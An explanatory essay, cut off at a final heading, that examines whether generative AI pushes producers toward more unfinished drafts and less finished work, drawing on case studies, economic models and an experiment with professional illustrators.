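# Why generative AI may favour volume over quality: the last-20-percent problem in software and content

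## Where the last-20-percent argument comes from and what it says

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, music or computer code from a written request. The last-20-percent problem is that this software often produces most of a product quickly, but the remaining refinements still take much time and judgement. The percentage is a figure of speech, and writers on the subject put the hard remainder anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. Some of them also predict that, across whole markets, people will make more unfinished things instead of better finished ones if the first part of the work takes almost no effort and the last part still takes a great deal.

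Here, a *draft* is a version that looks complete and works in the ordinary case but hasn't been checked or refined. *Finishing* means turning a draft into a dependable product by checking, correcting and polishing it, handling rare cases, and connecting it to other systems.

### A school-trips app

Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, describe building an app for managing school trips by vibe coding, which means having an AI tool write a program from a description in ordinary language. One of them, a primary school teacher in Bucharest who had never written software, described the app in Romanian. The other, a database specialist, added four technical requirements. About seven minutes after they gave the text to Google AI Studio, they had an app with nine linked database tables, ten queries and six reports, all in good Romanian and filled with plausible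 sample data. When a user enrolled pupils in a class, the app listed only children who were at least six and had no class yet that year, as the description required. It also blocked duplicate entries for the same child.

Testing the app took the two of them more than 24 working hours. The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, but a date typed by hand went straight into the database, even one in the future. The app let them move a class trip to 2030, and then to the year 1. After they changed a child's birth date, the age column kept its old value. One table of totals had its headings shifted a column to the left. Most lists were unsorted, and several left out the town and county, so two schools with the same name in different towns looked identical.

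Those 24 hours produced a list of faults but no repairs, because the two planned to send the list back to the tool later. They were also looking for errors in a single app, and a teacher who only wanted to plan a trip might have stopped looking after an hour. The specialist built a comparable app by hand in about four hours, though he did not report how long it took to test.

A school could not depend on such an app without more checks than the two testers made. They examined the database, the queries, the backup file and the behaviour of the screens, but not security, which matters for an app that holds children's names and birth dates. In his December 2024 essay *The 70% problem*, Addy Osmani, who works on developer tools at Google, listed what impressive demonstrations usually lack: error messages that ordinary users understand, handling of rare cases so that they do not crash the program,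 access for disabled users, and decent performance on slow devices and connections. His essays gave the current argument much of its vocabulary.

### From a programmers' joke to a 1000-fold speedup

The complaint behind the last-20-percent argument is older than generative AI. In September 1985, the computer scientist Jon Bentley published *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a collection of maxims that readers had sent to his magazine column. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs contributed what people now call the ninety-ninety rule, that the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time and the remaining 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. The percentages add up to 180 as a joke about schedules, since a program that seems nearly done is often only halfway there. Bentley told readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt.

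Two other contributors to the column come closer to an explanation. Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that less than 10 percent of a program's code concerns its ostensible purpose, while the rest handles input, validation and other housekeeping. The typed dates in the school-trips app are part of that housekeeping. Marc Donner of IBM sorted his own bugs and found that 80 percent were syntax errors, the programming equivalent of misspellings. Most of the rest were also minor, and only 0.8 percent were hard.

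In April 2024 Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal, applied the idea to generative AI in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his weblog. Marlinspike found that he could build 90 percent of a solution very quickly, but thought the last 10 percent was usually the part that really mattered. He was talking about products with an AI model inside them, such as a search tool whose answers are mostly great and sometimes wrong. With "a black box at the center of the product", he felt much less able to trace a fault to its cause than an engineer normally is, and he wondered whether some of these products would always be mediocre. He did not address code written with AI.

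Osmani did, eight months later. He took the figure of 70 percent from a tweet about how people who cannot program get 70 percent of the way to a working app surprisingly fast and then stall. He called the typical stall "two steps back". The user asks the AI to fix a small bug, the fix breaks something else, and the next fix creates two more faults. An experienced engineer can get out of this loop by reasoning about the cause, but a beginner cannot, so Osmani thought that AI tools helped senior engineers more than junior ones. He had watched seniors break generated code into smaller parts and add the cases that the AI had missed, while juniors tended to accept what they got. He also noticed that engineers were reporting dramatic gains in productivity while the software he used every day did not seem to be getting better, which points towards the larger prediction. His explanation was that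 coding speed may never have been the main limit on quality.

By January 2026 the tools had changed enough that Osmani wrote a sequel, *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, about agents, AI systems that plan, write and test code over many steps without waiting for instructions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had written that within a few weeks he went from writing about 80 percent of his code himself, with some automatic completion, to leaving 80 percent to agents. Osmani's essay conflates Karpathy's figure, which is a share of the coding, with the earlier 70 percent, which was a share of the way to a usable product.

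His account of the errors is more useful than the number. Agents now made few of the syntax errors that filled most of Donner's list. Their typical mistake was to misunderstand the request early and build a whole feature on the misunderstanding, which nobody noticed until several changes later. Such a fault is hard to find because the code runs. Osmani admitted that he had skimmed and accepted a feature of this sort after its tests passed, and three days later could not explain how it worked. He called this comprehension debt, a term he credited to Jeremy Twei. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), published in March, defines it as the growing gap between the code that exists and the code that any person understands. Osmani thought 80 percent could be plenty for personal projects, early trial versions, and small teams starting from nothing.

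The most extreme estimates come from *Seeing things through in the age of AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large readership in AI research. The writer estimates that AI speeds up drafting 1000-fold and finishing 2-fold at best. A 1000-fold speedup turns a 40-hour week into about two and a half minutes, roughly the time one request takes. For finishing, the writer gives the examples of a research paper that needed a month of polishing and now needs two weeks, and a video game that took three years and now takes two, a 1.5-fold speedup. The writer also extends the claim from software to essays, films and mathematical proofs, and argues that the result is a flood of half-finished work that overwhelms the referees, editors and moderators who have to sort it.

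### Estimates and a partial measurement

All of these numbers are practitioners' estimates. Cargill was joking, Osmani borrowed his 70 percent from a tweet, and the LessWrong writer offers the twofold figure as personal experience. None of them timed similar projects with and without AI.

Other people's experience varies. The investor Tomasz Tunguz keeps a log of his blog posts, which an AI now drafts in seconds. He expected to publish faster but did not, because he still made a median of 136 line edits per post. His log fits the claim that finishing remains slow, but it fits the prediction about unfinished work much less well, since he kept editing. In May, Willison (2026) collected a comment from a person with ADHD who is completing side projects for the first time, because AI gets the projects working before boredom sets in. The estimates also go out of date quickly as models improve.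 In *The Wall*, gk3fyi describes leaving a piece of writing stuck for over a year until a new model got it past the difficult section.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement for web apps. It gave 16 AI models written descriptions of apps and up to five hours to build each one. A second AI then tested every app by following scripted user tasks, such as creating an account and posting a message. In March 2026, 61.8 percent of the tasks worked in the best model's apps. The figure was 71 percent for apps that needed no outside services and 30 percent for those that had to handle both email and payments. Among apps that started, missing features caused almost half of the failures, and faulty logins or permissions caused another fifth. Newer models have since replaced all 16.

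The stronger models in the test pulled ahead mainly by producing fewer apps that scored zero. Even among the five best models, fewer than one app in ten was perfect. This fits the argument, because progress showed up first as more working drafts. But Tran and colleagues tested models working alone and did not measure how many hours a person would need to repair the remaining failures, which is what the 2-fold estimate is about.

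### The argument in steps

*Throughput* is the number of items a producer releases in a given time, and *quality* is how good an item is for its user.

1. Generative AI has made a plausible draft very cheap. The school-trips app is one of many examples, and few people dispute this step.
2. Finishing has become only somewhat cheaper. This step needs evidence, because it rests mostly on the estimates above.
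3. An hour of work therefore yields many more drafts than before, but only a little more finished work. This follows from steps 1 and 2 by arithmetic.
4. Buyers, employers or online platforms reward drafts well enough that several of them bring in more than one finished product does. This step needs evidence, and the answer probably differs from market to market.
5. Producers respond by releasing more drafts and finishing fewer products. This needs evidence too, since pride, reputation or a contract may hold them back.
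6. Throughput rises and average quality falls. This needs evidence, and the fall can come about in more than one way.

Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion. A producer who saves a month on the draft could spend that month on finishing. Osmani hoped for this in 2024, when he suggested that AI might free developers to care about details. Whether producers do this or make more drafts depends on what a draft earns compared with a finished product, so most of the disagreement is about steps 4 and 5.

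### Three routes to a lower average

Suppose ten studios each release one app a year, and every app scores 8 out of 10. A few years later, forty apps come out each year, and their average score is 5. At least three histories could explain this change.

- **The same producers stop earlier.** Each of the ten studios now releases four apps and leaves all of them at 5. This is what the argument in its strict form predicts.
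- **Low-quality entrants join.** The ten studios still release one app each at 8, and thirty newcomers who could not have made an app before release one each at 4. The average is again 5, although nobody's work has got worse.
- **Producers pass the finishing to others.** The studios release forty apps at 5 and leave colleagues, volunteers or customers to find and fix the faults. The apps may well reach 8 in the end, but somebody else has paid for the improvement with their time.

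People call all three *slop*, a common term for low-quality AI output released in bulk with little checking. Willison was already using it in May 2024 for AI content that nobody wanted. In March, Willison (2026) quoted a narrower definition, that slop takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. This definition is about passing work on to others, and the example given with it is a colleague who forwards raw AI output. It would not cover a clumsy app that a teacher makes for her own class.

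Researchers cannot distinguish the three histories from averages alone. They need to know who made what, and when. Several studies in this field use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change in a similar group that did not. If code warnings rise by 30 percent among teams that adopted an AI tool and by 10 percent among teams that did not, researchers attribute the 20-point gap to the tool, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Such a study follows the same producers over time, so it can detect whether they stop work earlier, but it leaves out newcomers.

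### Why quality always needs a stand-in

No study measures quality directly, because users want different things from a product and some faults stay hidden for years. Bentley described a colleague who introduced a bug while speeding up one routine in a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine. Nothing called that routine in more than 100,000 uses of the compiler, so the bug went unnoticed for two years, and any quality score from that time would have missed it.

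Researchers therefore count something they can see, such as expert scores, customer ratings, sales or warnings from a program that scans code for likely errors. Each of these measures covers part of what a user cares about. Tran and colleagues use the share of scripted tasks that an app passes, and count a task as passed once 90 percent of its steps succeed. They did not assess security, visual design, or how easily a programmer could read the code. A script would have caught the worst fault in the school-trips app only if it typed the dates instead of picking them from the calendar. The results also depend on which judge is used. When three people checked a sample of the apps by hand, their verdicts on individual steps matched those of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 86 percent of the time, and those of GPT-5.2 only 36 percent of the time.

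## When it pays to stop at the draft

The fourth and fifth steps of the argument are about whether a producer who can make a passable app in an hour will spend another ten hours on it. If the producer cares only about income, the decision is arithmetic, and a few illustrative numbers show why the answer can change when AI arrives.

### Two ways to spend 1,200 hours

Suppose that a draft takes *a* hours and sells for *D*, and that finishing it takes *b* more hours and raises the price to *F*. Suppose too that the producer can sell any number of items at these prices. An hour of drafting then earns D/a, while an hour of finishing adds (F − D)/b to the price of something that already exists. The producer should finish only if

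(F − D)/b > D/a

Comparing total earnings gives the same result. Someone who sells only drafts earns D/a per hour, and someone who finishes everything earns F/(a + b) per hour. Finishing everything earns more when aF > aD + bD, which rearranges into the inequality above.

Suppose a draft sells for $60 and a finished item for $100. Before AI, a draft takes 40 hours and finishing it takes another 20, so finishing adds $2 an hour while drafting earns $1.50. With AI, a draft takes 1 hour and finishing it takes another 10. Finishing now adds $4 an hour, twice as much as before, but drafting earns $60 an hour.

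| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for a draft | 40 | 1 |
| Extra hours to finish it | 20 | 10 |
| Drafts from 1,200 hours | 30, worth 1,800 | 1,200, worth 72,000 |
| Finished items from 1,200 hours | 20, worth 2,000 | about 109, worth 10,900 |

The producer used to finish every draft but now finishes none, even though AI has halved the time finishing takes, because it made drafting 40 times faster. A tool that made both drafting and finishing ten times faster would not have changed the producer's decision to finish.

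Finishing pays only if F/D is greater than 1 + b/a. Before AI, buyers had to pay more than 1.5 times as much for a finished item as for a draft, and they paid 1.67 times as much. With AI, they would have to pay more than 11 times as much. If the LessWrong writer's estimates were right, and AI sped up drafting 1000-fold, the same producer would need a finished item to sell for more than 251 times the price of a draft. Better AI could also make finishing pay again. At prices of 60 and 100, this would happen once finishing took less than 40 minutes per item.

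Real work seldom divides neatly into draft and finished product, and a producer can stop at any point. The general version of the rule is to leave an item when another hour on it would add less value than an hour yields on average across all the items. Ecologists apply this rule to foraging animals. A person picking apples should leave a tree sooner if the next tree is close by, and a producer should likewise leave an item sooner if the next draft takes less time to make. Finding the stopping point requires knowing how quality rises with time spent, which researchers have measured for professional illustrators.

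### When finishing pays again

The example assumes that 1,200 drafts sell as easily as 30. If many more drafts reach the market, their price should fall. A producer who finishes everything earns 100 for 11 hours' work, or about 9.1 per hour, so finishing becomes more profitable than stopping at the draft once a draft sells for less than about 9.1. Producers who can do either kind of work would then start switching back to finishing, which should keep the price of a draft from falling much further.

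This reversal happens only if the price of finished items holds up. If drafts fall to 9 and finished items fall to 50 at the same time, finishing earns only about 4.5 per hour and drafting still pays more. A similar general decline may be happening on Amazon. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty and Liu (2026) found that revenue per selling book fell in most genres, and that books without AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI had spread most.

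A limit on sales gives the producer a reason to finish some items. Suppose the producer can sell only 300 items at the old prices. Drafting them takes 300 hours, and because a 301st draft would go unsold, the producer spends the remaining 900 hours finishing 90 of them. The producer earns 21,600 and releases 90 finished items and 210 drafts, compared with 20 finished items and no drafts before AI. The average item is worse, but there are more than four times as many finished ones. A producer with buyers for only 109 items would finish all of them.

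Stopping at the draft makes more sense when nobody can predict which item will be a hit, because each extra draft is another chance at one. Economists have applied this idea to books.

### A firm with one product

Many producers cannot sell a second item. A company that makes one payroll program gains nothing from releasing 1,200 versions of it, so skipping an hour of finishing saves it only the cost of the labour. Suppose an hour costs 1.5, finishing raises the price by 40, and AI cuts the time needed to finish from 20 hours to 10. The cost of finishing falls from 30 to 15 and the gain rises from 10 to 25, so AI gives the company more reason to finish.

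With AI, an hour of finishing adds 4 in value for both kinds of producer. The firm with one product could gain only 1.5 by using that hour for something else, so it does better to finish, whereas the producer who can always sell another draft could gain 60 by moving on. Most disagreements about whether AI will raise or lower quality arise because people have different producers in mind.

Economists who expect generative AI to improve work usually assume that people will spend the time it saves on their remaining tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay, Joshua Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model this as a worker with a fixed amount of time and several essential tasks, whose qualities are multiplied to give the quality of the whole. Suppose the worker has 10 hours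 for two tasks, and the quality of each is the hours spent on it divided by 10. Splitting the time evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.5, the same as the worker managed, the worker can spend all 10 hours on the other, and the result rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The model assumes that the worker cannot use the free hours to start another product, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. A freelancer who can take on new clients is closer to the producer with 1,200 drafts. Gans also acknowledges that a law firm might hire fewer lawyers, keeping the benefit of the saved time while the quality of its advice stays the same.

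### How long to check a draft

Checking is the easiest part of finishing to cut short. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a sensible worker should check an AI draft. In one example, if the draft contains an error, the error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with later if missed. The worker should keep checking until the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

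If 20 percent of the AI's drafts contain an error, a draft is worth checking for about 16 minutes. If a better model errs in only 2 percent of drafts, that falls to about 4 minutes. In both cases 0.85 percent of the work goes out with an error, so the better model saves time without improving quality. Quality improves only when the model's own error rate drops below 0.85 percent, and from then on the worker has no reason to check.

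So a careful worker with an improving model produces more at constant quality, a milder outcome than the last-20-percent problem predicts. This result depends on the worker counting all 600 minutes of later trouble. If most of that trouble falls on customers and the worker counts only 60 minutes of it, the worker stops checking when the chance of an undetected error is still 10 percent. Lijo also treats a minute of checking as equal to a minute of later repair. A worker who could use that minute to make and sell another draft would stop checking sooner.

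Trusting the AI too much has a similar effect. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The subjects were AI systems, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how people behave.

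Lijo suggests judging whether the faster work is worth it by dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix on average.

### When buyers cannot see the difference

Buyers in the example pay 100 for a finished item and 60 for a draft, so they must be able to tell the two apart, but many buyers can't. A parent or head teacher glancing at the school-trips app would probably have seen a working program.

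If buyers cannot tell finished items from drafts, every item sells at the same price. Suppose buyers know that half the items on sale are finished, so they pay 80 for any item. A producer who ships a draft also gets 80 and saves 10 hours. As more producers do the same, buyers notice that average quality has dropped, and the price falls towards 60. Finishing an item does not raise its price, so even the firm with one product would lose 15 by doing it.

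The economist George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this kind of ignorance can destroy a market. The owner of a used car knows better than the buyer whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car. In the paper's numerical example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so if both sides could see the quality, every car would be sold, at a gain of half its quality. But when buyers can't see the quality and the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. Lowering the price drives out the better of the remaining cars. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

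In Akerlof's model, owners cannot change the quality of their cars, so the good ones leave the market. But producers of software or pictures choose how good to make their products, so they can stay in the market and stop finishing them. Akerlof's account of the incentive still applies. When buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good work goes to the whole group of sellers and very little to the seller who did it. The market for drafts also need not vanish, since buyers still value a draft at 60.

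AI may have widened the gap between what sellers and buyers know. A tidy interface or a fluent text used to take effort, so it gave buyers a rough sign that the producer had worked on the rest as well. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models what happens to anyone who certifies quality when this sign takes little effort to produce. Its main case is academic journals, but it also applies the model to app stores, where substance is how well an app works and presentation is its screenshots and description.

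In the model, the certifier encourages substantive work only if the reward for extra polish, relative to extra substance, stays below a limit. That limit falls as polish becomes easier to produce, so reviewers can go from encouraging good work to discouraging it without changing their habits. The certificate can also lose its value. If an app store features too many clones, developers of good apps have less reason to seek the label, which leaves a larger share of clones among the apps that carry it. Bichler and Gopal find that past a certain amount of junk, the healthy state disappears suddenly. They recommend that reviewers commit to ignoring presentation when it is easy to produce, and accept that their judgments will sometimes be less accurate.

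Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as ways to counter buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee makes the seller pay for faults, and a brand name lets disappointed buyers punish the seller by avoiding its other products. Both restore some of the price difference between a draft and a finished item. They probably suit an established company better than an anonymous newcomer who can open another account after bad reviews.

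Partial information about quality can help too. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a simulated market of AI systems, some of them bad, and let participants hand decisions over to a system of their choice. Without any information about quality, participants used the systems too little when few were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little over the rounds. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. The benefit shrank when most systems were bad. The experiment did not include sellers who could polish their products to look better, which is the problem that Bichler and Gopal describe.

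### Information pollution

Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang have published two models that extend this reasoning from one producer to a whole market. They derive their results from assumptions and do not test them on real producers or buyers. Both models include simulations, but these show only what follows from the rules the two economists wrote for the simulated people.

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a market in which producers make online content with a mixture of AI and skilled human labour, a single platform decides what to show, and readers decide whether to check what they read. The key assumption concerns the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a producer with an elasticity of 1.5 uses about 1.5 percent more AI for each hour of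 human work. When the elasticity is above 1, AI takes a growing share of the budget as it gets cheaper, because producers readily swap people for it. When it is below 1, producers need both inputs together, and human work ends up as the main expense as AI gets cheaper.

Zhang and Zhang assume that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content, so cheaper AI cuts the cost of low-quality content more. Their simulation uses values of 1.5 and 0.75. With its settings, halving the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by about 46 percent and the cost of high-quality content by about 16 percent. Part of this gap arises because the settings also give AI more weight in making low-quality content. If AI became free, low-quality content would cost nothing, while high-quality content would still cost about 28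 percent of its original cost because it would still need human work.

In the model, the market also fails to correct the problem, for three reasons. Producers do not bear the harm their misleading content does, the platform earns advertising money from engagement regardless of quality, and readers who check facts make the whole market more reliable without being paid for it. Zhang and Zhang call the result the paradox of AI progress, in which cheaper AI brings more low-quality content and leaves society worse off. In their simulation, low-quality content takes 57 percent of readers' attention when AI costs 1.4 units and 95 percent when it costs 0.6. The link between AI's price and overall welfare is much weaker, with a correlation of 0.17.

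The model's pessimistic conclusions depend largely on its definition of low-quality content as simple to produce, possibly misleading or false, and harmful to readers. That definition fits a fake news site better than a clumsy but usable app. In the 1,200-hour example, buyers would rather have the draft than nothing.

### A market that splits in two

The second model, from *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), leaves room for useful cheap content. "Non-convex" refers to the cost of quality. Creators can work by hand, where each improvement costs more than the last, or use AI, which makes any quality up to a ceiling very cheap. In the baseline, the ceiling is 65 percent of the human level. Anyone who wants to go above it has to do the whole job by hand, so the cost jumps at that point.

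The least skilled creators leave the market, and those in the middle use AI and all produce work at its quality ceiling. Only the most skilled still work by hand. Nobody offers work slightly above the ceiling, because the slightly higher price would not cover the jump in cost. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow", because good but not outstanding work used to fill it.

In this model, unlike in the last-20-percent argument, a creator cannot spend ten hours improving an AI draft, because the only way past the ceiling is to start again by hand. The model therefore leaves out the choice that the stopping rule describes. If people can improve AI drafts, products just above the ceiling take less work to make and the gap may fill, so the hollow middle is most plausible where an AI draft does not help someone who wants to do better.

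Whether buyers lose from the split depends on a second assumption, that every buyer bears a hidden search cost, which rises with the amount of AI content on the market. This cost must be weighed against a gain in *consumer surplus*, the value buyers get from a product beyond its price. A buyer who values a draft at 70 and pays 60 has a surplus of 10. If a large supply of drafts pushes the price down to 9, the surplus rises to 61.

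In the baseline simulation, the gains are much larger than the harm. The share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4 percent to 48.2 percent, because many could not afford human work before, and consumer surplus roughly quadruples. Total welfare, which also counts producers' profits, rises from 0.264 to 0.952. Welfare falls only when buyers are very sensitive to the clutter. At a sensitivity of 0.5 in the model's units, more AI content always raises welfare. At 2.5 or more, welfare drops sharply as AI content spreads, and some people who would have bought high-quality work stop searching for it.

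Cheap AI content can lower welfare in this model, but whether it does depends on a sensitivity setting that Zhang and Zhang chose. They say in their list of settings that they set it at 2.0 to produce a curve that rises and then falls. A computer search also picked settings under which some of the simulated human creators would survive, so the 18 percent survival rate is partly a product of the search.

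Consumer surplus can also come from products that nobody would otherwise have made. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) makes this case for low-quality AI content in general. People want very specific things, most of which have too few buyers to repay the cost of making them properly. A teacher who needs an app for one school, for example, might have to choose between a rough draft and nothing. But cheap production also helps an employee churn out reports that nobody believes in, or a dictator produce enough propaganda to keep popular support, so a rise in the number of satisfied producers is weak evidence that anyone else is better off.

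## An experiment with professional illustrators

Whether stopping at the draft is worthwhile depends on the *quality curve*, a graph of quality against the time spent on one piece of work. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured these curves for artists with and without an image generator, and recorded when each artist decided to stop.

### Two pictures in one day

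In the summer of 2024 the researchers recruited 219 artists through Chinese social media, a freelancers' website and art schools. Each artist made two illustrations on the same day, both for short passages from well-known novels, and could spend up to 150 minutes on each. Nobody had AI for the first. For the second, 168 artists chosen at random had a half-hour lesson in Tiamat, an image generator comparable to Midjourney that takes requests in Chinese, and could then use it. The other 51 worked without AI again, to show whether artists get faster or more tired on a second picture anyway.

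Every artist earned a basic fee of 100 yuan, about $14. In each round the best picture also won 10,000 yuan, a hundred times the basic fee. Two more won 5,000 yuan each, another five won 2,000 each, and the rest won no prize. The artists did not know how many others were competing.

The artists filmed their screens or drawing tables, and Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Twelve art professors and working professionals then scored the snapshots and the finished pictures from 0 to 100, and at least five of them judged each image. The judges did not know who had made an image or whether the artist had used AI. No judge saw two stages of the same picture, so nobody could reward an artist for visible progress.

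Chen and colleagues describe the group as professional and student artists, but most were closer to students. The average age was 23, and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design.

### 53 points in a quarter of an hour

The average picture made with AI scored 53 after 15 minutes, a score the same artists needed an hour to reach by hand. AI raised quality significantly during the first hour, but after 90 minutes the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and artists who worked the full 150 minutes did about equally well either way. Pictures drawn by hand improved measurably with each additional 15 minutes until the 120-minute mark, while the improvements with AI had faded to roughly zero after 60 minutes.

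Chen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work that remains. An artist working by hand adds details one at a time, and most of them improve the picture. The generator supplies the details all at once, so the artist spends the remaining time adjusting them and trying other ideas, which often does not raise the score.

The curves are based on only 146 of the 219 artists, because the rest left no usable recordings. Those 146 were on average more than two years older than the others. The AI curve also excludes the 21 percent of artists with access to the generator who chose not to use it. Artists who stopped early are missing from the later part of the curve, which could distort its shape, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they carried each early finisher's last score forward. The curves of artists who drew both pictures by hand barely changed from the first picture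 to the second. The flattening is therefore probably real, at least for this generator and these artists.

### Less time, about the same quality

Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes, relative to the change among the 51 artists without it. By hand, most artists worked up to the time limit. With AI, many still did, but a new cluster stopped at around 60 minutes, where the curve goes flat.

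Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Poor pictures became rarer and strong ones more common. The artists stopped earlier, as the strict form of the last-20-percent argument predicts, but their work did not get worse on average.

Chen and colleagues also compared each artist's second picture with the first. Among the artists with access to AI, the changes went as follows:

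| | Higher quality | Lower quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | 47% | 30% | 77% |
| More time | 17% | 6% | 23% |
| Total | 64% | 36% | 100% |

They read the 30 percent who worked less and scored lower as people who deliberately gave up quality to save time. Some of them probably did. But an artist's scores on two different passages vary even when nothing else changes, and among the artists without AI, the correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.43. If AI had no effect at all, about half of the artists would score lower the second time. Only 36 percent did, and some of them would have scored lower anyway, so 36 percent can't be the share of artists whose work AI made worse. The overall pattern in the table differed significantly from the pattern among the artists without AI, but that difference doesn't show how many individuals lost quality because of the tool.

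The paper also predicts a "hollowing out of the middle", in which companies either aim for the very best work or settle for good enough. Zhang and Zhang's model of a market that splits in two makes a similar prediction. The illustrators' pictures show no such split in quality. Their working times formed two clusters, but their final scores still had a single peak, because the time an artist spent no longer predicted the score when they used AI. When they worked by hand, ten more minutes of work went with about 0.3 more points.

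### Lower returns or lost drive

Chen and colleagues use "worse motivation" in their paper's title to mean that another quarter of an hour brings less improvement, so there is less reason to carry on, rather than that the artists cared less. HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), a university magazine article for which Gong gave an interview, describes the artists who stopped after an hour as making a "rational trade-off".

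Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring how an artist's chance of stopping depended on progress in the previous 15 minutes. If the picture had improved by 10 points less, the artist was 3 percentage points more likely to stop, and this link was equally strong with and without AI. They conclude that the artists followed the same stopping rule in both cases, but applied it to a flatter progress curve when using AI. The rule is similar to an apple picker leaving a tree once the picking gets slow.

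The rule was not quite the same, however. For an artist whose picture had not improved in the previous 15 minutes, the estimated chance of stopping was about 10 percent on the first picture, made by hand, and 17 percent on the second, made with AI. If progress stayed at zero for an hour and a half, those rates would leave 53 percent of the artists still working by hand but only 32 percent still working with AI. For artists who did not use AI on either picture, the chance of stopping rose by less than 2 points between pictures. So artists with AI seem to have been quicker to stop at any given rate of progress, as they would be if they had lost drive.

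Rough estimates and noisy scores weaken that reading. The gap between 10 and 17 percent could be chance, and different judges may have scored successive snapshots of the same picture. Noise in the scores makes the link between slow progress and stopping look weaker than it is, so some of the stopping caused by slow progress looks like a general readiness to quit. Falling returns are the simpler explanation, though the experiment can't rule out that AI also made the work less absorbing.

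Nikolova and colleagues tested motivation more directly in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* (2026). They showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same three slogans encouraging people to drink water. Half of the participants read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI software had. Those who thought AI had written them were 3.4 percentage points less likely to volunteer a slogan of their own, a sizeable drop given that only 26 percent of all participants volunteered one. The participants had not worked with AI, though, and earned nothing for the extra slogan.

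In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people said they felt less intrinsically motivated by creative work done with AI than by work done alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers took an AI assistant away partway through a set of reading problems. People who had used it solved 76 percent of the last three problems, compared with 89 percent for those who never had it, and they skipped more. These results make it plausible that the illustrators lost some motivation too, but an artist competing for 10,000 yuan has more reason to persist than a survey participant.

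An illustrator who stopped after an hour gained free time but could not use it to make and sell another picture. The experiment therefore shows that people stop when further work brings little improvement, but not whether they would have used the saved time to make more drafts. The *HKU Bulletin* article goes beyond this evidence when it adds that people in fields such as marketing might find it more profitable to trade quality for quantity.

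### Does the curve have to flatten?

Chen and colleagues call the flattening "a mathematical inevitability" and expect it in academic papers and business reports as well. They state that their argument assumes the time needed to reach excellence stays fixed.

Suppose an excellent picture scores 70, and an artist working by hand reaches 53 after 60 minutes and 70 after 150. The last 17 points take 90 minutes, a gain of about 2.8 points per quarter of an hour. With AI, the artist reaches 53 after 15 minutes. If reaching 70 still takes 150 minutes in total, the last 17 points now take 135 minutes, and the artist gains only about 1.9 points per quarter of an hour. The curve of quality against time must therefore be flatter over those last 17 points.

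But the condition also means that finishing has become slower, since the same 17 points take 135 minutes instead of 90, whereas the last-20-percent argument depends on finishing having become somewhat faster. If the last 17 points still took 90 minutes, the artist would reach 70 after 105 minutes and gain 2.8 points per quarter of an hour, as before. If AI also cut the finishing time to 45 minutes, the artist would gain 5.7 points per quarter of an hour and have more reason to carry on than without AI.

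Starting from a draft of a given quality, AI lowers the return on finishing only if it lengthens the last stretch. Tiamat seems to have done that, since the two curves came together towards the end of the session. Perhaps it is harder to improve a picture that somebody else composed. A generator that could reliably change one detail on request without disturbing the rest would shorten the last stretch, and a better one might start well above 53. Tiamat is a 2024 tool, so its curve may not hold for later ones.

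The incentive to make more drafts can exist without a flatter curve. In the 1,200-hour example, the producer stopped finishing drafts because drafting had become so much faster, even though finishing had become faster too.

### Writers who got faster and better

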